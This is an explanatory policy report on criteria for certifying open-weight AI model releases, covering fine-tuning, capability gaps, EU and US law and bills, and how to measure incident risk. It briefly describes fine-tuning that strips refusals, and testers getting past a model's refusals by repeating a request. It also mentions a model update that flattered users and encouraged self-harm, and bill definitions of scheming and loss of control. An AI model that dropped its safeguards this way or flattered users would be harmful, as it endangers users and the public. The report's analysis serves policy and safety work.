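# Criteria for certifying an open-weight AI release: incident risk, misuse mitigation and the public interest

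## What an open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States all publish large language models this way. Other companies, including Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Publishing the weights frees users from dependence on the developer, but it also ends the developer's control over what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. Any check on a release therefore has to come before it. One such check would be certification, a formal finding by an authority or an approved assessor that a release meets set criteria.

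### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. A computer turns text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights by multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The weights start out random, and during training a computer adjusts them repeatedly, over trillions of words, to improve the predictions.

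Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). A software directory lists the full download at 2.22 terabytes, about two bytes per weight, and the most compressed version at 626 gigabytes. Either fits on a hard drive sold in ordinary shops. Running a model of that size takes specialised hardware, though much smaller open models run on personal devices.

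Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. The same procedure can remove a model's safeguards if the examples show it complying with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. It adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious.

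### Degrees of openness

With a closed model, the user sends a request to the provider, whose computers run the model and return only the answer. In an open-weight release, the developer hands over the model itself. A fully open-source release must meet further conditions under the Open Source AI Definition of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that approves open-source software licences. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

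Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the definition requires. It is possible, though. Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Licences also vary. Amazon wrote its own for Ergo, and Mistral planned a custom one for Large 4, its one-trillion-parameter model of October 2026. OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum, on which a developer can open or restrict code, documentation, data and weights separately.

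The weights matter most for misuse. Someone who has them can run and retrain the model without the original data, and a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it. Withholding the data recipe does little to hinder an attacker, but it deprives an outside assessor of one way to find out what the model has learned.

A model's openness can also change over time. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned to test it for about three weeks with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Until the weights are published, the model is closed and the developer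 can still decide not to release them.

A model can change between its preview and its release, so a certificate would have to name the exact weights it covers. Mistral kept training Large 4 after the 6 October preview, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% for the preview to 41% for the published model. An assessor who tested only the preview would have tested a weaker model than the one published.

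### What a developer gives up

The provider of a closed model sees every request because they all pass through its servers. It can look for signs of abuse, ask customers who they are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. When someone runs a copy of an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer can't see the requests and has no account to close.

Providers of closed models commonly use filters, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but users can choose not to run them.

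Releasing a model's weights also makes its faults harder to repair. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI removed the faulty version from its service by restoring the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies they had already downloaded.

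Taking a model off the main download sites has some effect. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, and most people cannot run a trillion-parameter model that no company hosts. But people who intend harm have the strongest reason to keep a copy, and they are the ones a recall would need to reach. Others may also have modified the model and passed it on, often across borders, which makes it hard to establish how widely it has spread or who is accountable when it does harm.

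The only safeguards that stay with a released model are those the developer built into its weights. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on three public test sets, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure describes the model as published, before anyone has tried to alter it. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse training that makes a model refuse requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without altering the weights, by repeating the request a few times. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried a different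 approach, removing hacking material from the model's training data before release. This approach is attractive because users cannot unlock a skill the model never acquired and would have to teach it.

The permanence that worries regulators is also part of what users want. AISI counts it as a benefit that open models give users a dependable base no provider can alter or discontinue. Users can also keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing. Researchers can examine the model's internals. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, for instance, let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best of its day. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a phone to diagnose a diseased cassava plant from its leaf, even without a network, because the model runs on the phone.

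### Three criteria for a certificate

A certificate for an open-weight release could rest on three criteria. The release must not materially raise the risk of adverse incidents, meaning harmful events or near misses to which an AI model contributed. The developer must have taken reasonable measures to limit misuse. The release must serve the public interest when all its effects are counted. For the first criterion, the assessor looks at marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it.

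Suppose a small company publishes a model that writes fraudulent emails no better than a dozen models already free to download. Criminals gain nothing from it, so the release hardly changes the risk. Yet the company never trained the model to refuse such requests, ran no tests and gave no address for reports of abuse, though it could easily have done all three. The release passes the criterion on incident risk but fails the one on misuse mitigation. Even if the company fixes all of that, the release may or may not serve the public interest. Another model of the same quality may be worth very little to anyone, or a great deal if it is the first to handle some neglected language well. Conversely, a developer may apply every known safeguard to a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into hospital networks and still fail on risk, because users can remove the safeguards.

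### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release depends on what people can already get. A model that only matches existing open models adds little risk, but one that gives everyone an ability previously available only through monitored services may add a lot. Assessors therefore need to know early how large the capability gap is between open and closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures include the time since each model's release. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came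 out on 4 November, 29 days earlier.

The lag has not shrunk steadily over the series. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

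A single score hides how much results vary by index and task. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another index from the firm whose scores Raschka used. Amazon (2026) published a comparison in which the best open models match the best closed models on one task and fall far behind on another. The scores below are mostly from Amazon's own runs. Claude Fable 5.2 is the closed model that led Raschka's ranking.

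| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test of very long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

The last row, which covers long unsupervised tasks, suggests that the gap has not closed, although an assessor who relied on the first row would conclude that it had. Long unsupervised tasks are closer to what a serious attack on a computer network requires.

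AISI has measured hacking ability directly. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

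AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter. At the developers' list prices, one long network run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, though V4-Pro got less far.

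A newer estimate of the gap is slightly longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the longer estimate is poor evidence that the gap has widened. It also predates Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, as Epoch had published its result by 23 October.

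AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards. As an example of what is coming, it cites April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule. However, counting back six to seven months from Epoch's October figure gives late March or April 2026, about when the jumps occurred.

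Most widely used open-weight models come from outside the reach of any Western regulator. In August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues from this that an American ban would make matters worse, because users elsewhere would go on downloading Chinese models while the United States lost its chance to spread safer ones. That conclusion depends on American developers finding safeguards that last. Whether or not they do, refusing a certificate at home would leave every foreign model already published still available.

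## What laws and bills ask before weights are published

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to obtain a certificate before publishing a model's weights. The laws that apply to the largest models require developers to assess certain risks and to publish or file the results. The EU can also order a developer to withdraw a model after its release. Several draft bills in Congress would go further. Most would let the government stop a release it considers dangerous, and one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would forbid any release of an advanced model until the government approves it.

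If the regulator does nothing, a developer may publish under a law that gives the regulator power to block a release, but must wait under a law that requires approval. For a closed model, this mostly affects timing, because the regulator can still act after release. But if the weights are open, a regulator that has only a blocking power and needs another month to decide may lose its one chance to act.

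### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. It counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the European market, so it applies to a company in Beijing or Seattle that publishes weights for Europeans to use. Developers must ordinarily keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models only have to do the last two.

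To qualify for that exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. A custom licence such as Amazon's for Ergo would therefore need checking clause by clause.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, as the Act defines it. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate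 models below that threshold.

A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of weights a model uses for each fragment of text, times the number of fragments it trains on. Many large models use only a small share of their weights at a time. For a hypothetical model that has a trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them per fragment and trains on 40 trillion fragments, the estimate is 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just over the European threshold of 10²⁵, but only about an eighth of the 10²⁶ that the American state laws use. European law could therefore require a full risk assessment for a trillion-weight model that no American frontier law covers.

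The Act does not make developers wait for approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are strong against a closed model but weaker against open weights, because copies already downloaded would remain even if the Commission had the official download removed and put pressure on companies that host the model in Europe. The Commission's best opportunity to prevent harm from an open release is the notification, because a developer must send it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be well before training ends.

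The Act also deals poorly with changes made to a model after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so if the original developer doesn't address that risk before release, this part of the Act doesn't require anyone else to.

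### California's first attempt and the laws that followed

California came closest to certification with SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and that never became law. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* explains that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than any model at the time had needed, and models that matched their abilities with less computing. Early drafts required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities in the finished model. If they could not, they had to take precautions, including the ability to shut the model down completely. Developers also had to certify their compliance. In the version on LegiPlex, a new state division would have reviewed their annual certification reports, published summaries of its findings and charged fees for its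 work.

The shutdown duty alarmed open developers because they cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Read literally, it would have barred anyone from publishing the weights of a covered model that lacked the safety determination. Astral Codex Ten concludes that people who said the bill would ban open-source AI altogether were misrepresenting it. They had a point about the early wording, and later amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

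The legislature also replaced the pre-training determination with two duties. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. These duties are close to the first two criteria for a certificate, incident risk and misuse mitigation. The bill had no equivalent of the third, the public interest, because developers did not have to show that a release would benefit anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

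A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a shorter report. The state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

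SB 53 covers open weights without naming them, because it defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Its duty to guard weights against theft applies only to weights the developer has not released. The developer's report on its risk assessment may come out on the same day as the weights, so an outsider who found a serious flaw in the assessment would find it too late to prevent the release. The state has no power to delay the release in any case.

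Getting such wording right takes people who know how open development works. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, writes that proposed safety rules often assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. He describes how open-source developers found provisions in recent California proposals that didn't fit open development, and secured changes. He also warns of a shortage of capacity, because taking part in legislation requires legal and technical expertise.

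New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended law drops the prohibition and largely follows California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier AI law, and describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

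An open developer in these states therefore has to write down its assessment and stand by it, but need not persuade an official that the assessment is right. That may change in practice, depending on how closely the states examine what they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. An assessor learns little from a framework that nobody checks. If the states do check the frameworks and reports, these documents, which developers already have to produce, would supply much of the evidence that a certificate needs.

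### Federal review and the July letter

The federal government has moved in a different direction from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration shifted from the previous administration's focus on risk to winning the race with China, and began removing rules it considered a burden on innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. In the days before 4 June 2026, however, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige a company to submit a model.

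That summer the main argument over open weights concerned China. Masnick (2026) reports that the administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, amid talk in Washington of fighting Chinese AI. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea in July. According to Slater, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed it. The signatories argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can contribute to security. They accepted that the models carry risks and asked policymakers to address these with targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

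OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. Their absence soon attracted more attention than the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic did not sign, but said in a public reply that it did not favour a ban on open-weight models. Masnick argues that the company opposes a ban in name while favouring restrictions that would remove everything that makes open models good, and he points out that it has never released an open model.

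The signatories accepted targeted measures and Anthropic rejected a ban, so the two camps were closer than their quarrel made them seem. They disagree about which measures count as targeted. A law can require developers to test a model before publication without restricting users once the weights are out, but developers could meet a duty to control later use only by giving up open release, as the argument over SB 1047 had already shown. Both camps also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones.

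In August the administration gave open developers more than the letter had asked for. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported details of a framework for the voluntary review of advanced models, which emerged after White House officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The framework exempts open models, but it is unclear exactly which ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the exempt models as lower-cost, whereas Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes them as open-weight models made by US companies. An expensive American model such as Ergo would qualify under Hess's description but perhaps not under Dahlkamp and colleagues' description. Hess adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so developers could not check which models it exempts.

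Exempting open-weight models from a voluntary government review does not change what developers may release, but the government may then learn less about models nobody can recall than about models their developers can switch off. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects to the exemption for this reason. It argues that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights, which it regards as a separate business decision. It also concedes that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those incidents are a reason to review closed models, but a weak reason to exempt open ones, particularly if open models reach the same abilities a few months later.

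It is unclear how voluntary the federal arrangements still are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It also reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists the six companies that agreed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list does not include Amazon, which had published the leading American open-weight model two days before the announcement.

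### Bills that would let the government stop a release

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the first of their two federal drafts, on 4 June 2026. It is a 269-page discussion draft, meant to collect comments before they introduce a bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, one of the closed models behind the jump that AISI recorded in April, had persuaded her.

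The House draft bill to regulate AI would change little for someone publishing weights. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and task it with writing voluntary standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the duties on developers largely mirror those in the state laws. Large developers would publish a framework covering their risk thresholds, their safeguards and how they decide on deployment, and review it at least once a year. The contents of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* mention open source under support for people who maintain critical software and in a required report on the security of model weights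 and data centres, neither of which puts a condition on a release.

In July the same two sponsors published a second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would bring in outside auditors and give the Commerce Department power to intervene. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes how much the government would see under the bill but regrets that the government could still act only on large events. The bill would require developers to report several kinds of incident even if nobody was harmed, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model.

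The incident definitions in *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) suit a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. The first reportable incidents it lists are unauthorised access to weights, their modification and their theft. Once a developer has published the weights under a permissive licence, everyone has authority to download and modify them, so these incidents can't occur. Loss of control is harder to interpret, because a developer gives up control of an open-weight model on the day it publishes, and treating every release as an incident would be absurd. Yet if a modified copy later escapes from a user's control, the original developer may never hear of it. A bill covering both closed and open-weight models would need to specify who reports in that case.

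Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare it with two drafts from the first days of December, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a sharp change from June and from a September Senate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the September draft as combining a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws.

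Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms, which the table compares with those of the three December bills as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

| Draft | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who would evaluate models | When the government could stop a release |
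|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | By default, until it approves the release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised text | Independent verification organisations | If the model is dangerous, though with no binding federal safety standards |
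| Anthropic's draft | Leaked; the company has promised changes | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage |

Anthropic's draft has the narrowest blocking power of the four, limited to dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating since June.

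Safety advocates reacted with hostility to the draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

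The word "imminent" is the weakest part of the draft for open weights. Suppose evaluators find that a model is nearly able to guide an attack on a power grid, and that a skilled group could add the missing ability with a few months of fine-tuning. On the day of release, the danger is foreseeable but hard to call imminent. By the time it is imminent, the group has the weights, and an order to the developer achieves nothing. The wording is less of a problem for a closed model, because the government can wait until the danger is closer and then have the service shut down. Evaluations would also be periodic, so a developer could publish between two of them unless the schedule follows the release date.

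The MONITOR Act avoids both problems by making the developer wait, but this also keeps harmless models from users for as long as the review lasts. Small laboratories are less able to withstand the delay than large ones. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December 2026, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Schiff would have to reintroduce it.

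### Would the SAFE AI Act require permission to publish?

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the discussion draft on 2 December. One criticism of the bill is that developers would need federal permission to publish weights.

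In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill's sponsors promise mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier laboratories. Jacobs speaks of civil penalties and of "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy says that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders would check it. The statements do not mention open weights or contain the three criteria for a certificate. They give no reason to think the bill contains those criteria, though only the draft text can settle that.

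Jacobs describes an emergency power, which is much weaker than a permit requirement. Developers could publish unless the government intervened, and it could intervene only in serious cases. Hashim and colleagues describe something stricter, in which government evaluators would test models before any internal or external deployment, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. They reserve the term "licensing regime" for the MONITOR Act. But if developers may not deploy until the evaluators have finished, they have to wait for the government, as they would under a permit requirement.

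Whether the critics are right would depend on three points in the text. The first is whether "deployment" includes publishing weights. Drafters can easily make this explicit. ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a federal bill that lapsed, expressly defined "deploy" to include releasing an open-source model. The second is whether a developer may go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline. The third is which models count as frontier models, since a bill that required permission for only a handful of the largest would leave nearly all open releases unaffected.

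The bill's liability rules could affect open developers as much as its blocking power. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability extends to copies altered by strangers, a cautious company might keep its weights private even without an official order. Legislators could avoid this by holding the developer liable for the model as published and whoever alters it liable for the alteration.

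The bill's timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so several generations of weights could be public before anyone had to meet the standards.

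### Legal protection as an alternative

Congress is also considering ways to encourage open releases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such promotion is based on the assumption that American models are safer, which certification could test.

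The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) starts from the same worry, that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of open weights. It proposes a safe harbour for open-weight developers, which would protect them from legal liability if they met conditions set in advance. A certificate could work the same way. Developers could publish without one, but those that earned one would be protected from some claims. Most careful developers would then have a reason to apply, and no official could stop a release merely by failing to answer. The scheme would not address developers that expect never to face an American court, or models so dangerous that compensation afterwards would be no remedy. For those cases, a government would still need the power to block a release before publication and a rule for when to use it.

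## When a release materially raises the risk of incidents

A certificate that rules out any "material" increase in incident risk is of little use unless it defines an incident, the baseline for comparison and the largest increase allowed. Existing laws and bills define incidents very differently. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for large models both rely on the word "material" without defining it.

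### What counts as an incident

The broadest definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and collect data on how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Developers who refused to take part could not deploy a model, and the bill counts an open-source release as deployment. An adverse AI incident can involve:

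- loss of control over the model
- a risk that an adversary of the United States turns it into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets
- "scheming", meaning that the model deceives its designers or operators
- an attempt at any of these.

The definition of an adverse incident has no minimum level of harm. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to the instructions of a designer or operator. Taken literally, this means a chatbot causes an adverse incident if it replies in French after its operator asked for English. An assessor who counted such events would find them constantly in every model and learn little about which releases are dangerous. The assessor also couldn't count a "risk of weaponization", because a risk isn't an event.

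The same definition may miss ordinary crime, because the bill does not specify whose intentions count. When a fraudster uses an open model to steal from pensioners, the model does what its operator wants but operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The company that designs a closed model often operates it too, but an open release separates the two roles.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its definition of a "critical safety incident", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes harm from a catastrophic risk. This is a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Lesser harm counts only if somebody is hurt because someone stole or tampered with the weights or because the developer lost control of the model.

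The same figures appear in an Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is easy to state and excludes trivial faults, but it also excludes large total harm spread over many events. If criminals used an open model to steal $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, they would take $1.5 billion, though no single theft would come near the threshold.

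SB 53's list of what the model must have done has a more serious gap for open weights. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a gang directs an open model step by step through an attack on a group of hospitals, and 60 patients die. This is a central example of how people could misuse open weights, but it would probably fall outside the definition because the gang supervised the model. The Illinois bill has a similar gap for children. It covers only chatbots that the model's developer operates and that have at least a million monthly users, so the same weights in someone else's app would not count.

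The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. A single death is a serious incident under the Code, and developers must report it within ten days. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

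The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report some capabilities before anyone has used them. Developers would have seven days to report that a model could materially help people attack important software or acquire weapons of mass destruction.

| Text | Status | Smallest event that counts | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
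| U.S. Senate bill | Introduced in September 2025 | An attempt, or a disobeyed instruction | Attempts count as incidents |
| SB 53 | In force | One injury after theft of weights or loss of control; for most other harm, more than 50 people or $1 billion | Only a model's deception of its developer can count without harm |
| EU Code | Voluntary | Serious harm to one person's health | Developers track them and may have to redo the risk assessment |
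| U.S. House of Representatives bill | Draft text of June 2026 | A dangerous capability | Reportable if only luck prevented serious harm |

These definitions serve other purposes, mostly deciding what a developer must report, so none suits a certificate unchanged. A certificate needs events that an assessor can count both with and without the release. If the severity threshold is very low, routine faults make up most of the count. If it is as high as 50 deaths, there are almost no past cases from which to estimate a change. A workable compromise would be to count completed harms in several bands of severity, starting at one death or serious injury, and to treat near misses and dangerous capabilities as evidence about how often those harms will occur.

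### From incidents to a number

For one type of deliberate harm, the basic calculation is short:

**added incidents per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the release − chance of success without it)**

Suppose criminals try to break into hospital networks 200 times a year and 0.10% of the attempts cause serious harm. That is 0.2 incidents a year on average, or one every five years. If a new open model raises the rate to 0.15%, the average rises to 0.3 a year. A developer who says the release adds one incident per decade and a critic who says it raises the risk by 50% would both be right.

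A rule therefore has to specify whether it limits the relative or the absolute increase in incidents. The hospital release far exceeds a limit of a 10% relative increase but is well within a limit of half an added incident a year. A release that increased a more common harm, such as serious fraud, from 1,000 incidents a year to 1,010 would pass the first limit, because the rise is only 1%. It would fail the second, because it adds ten incidents a year, a hundred times as many as the hospital release.

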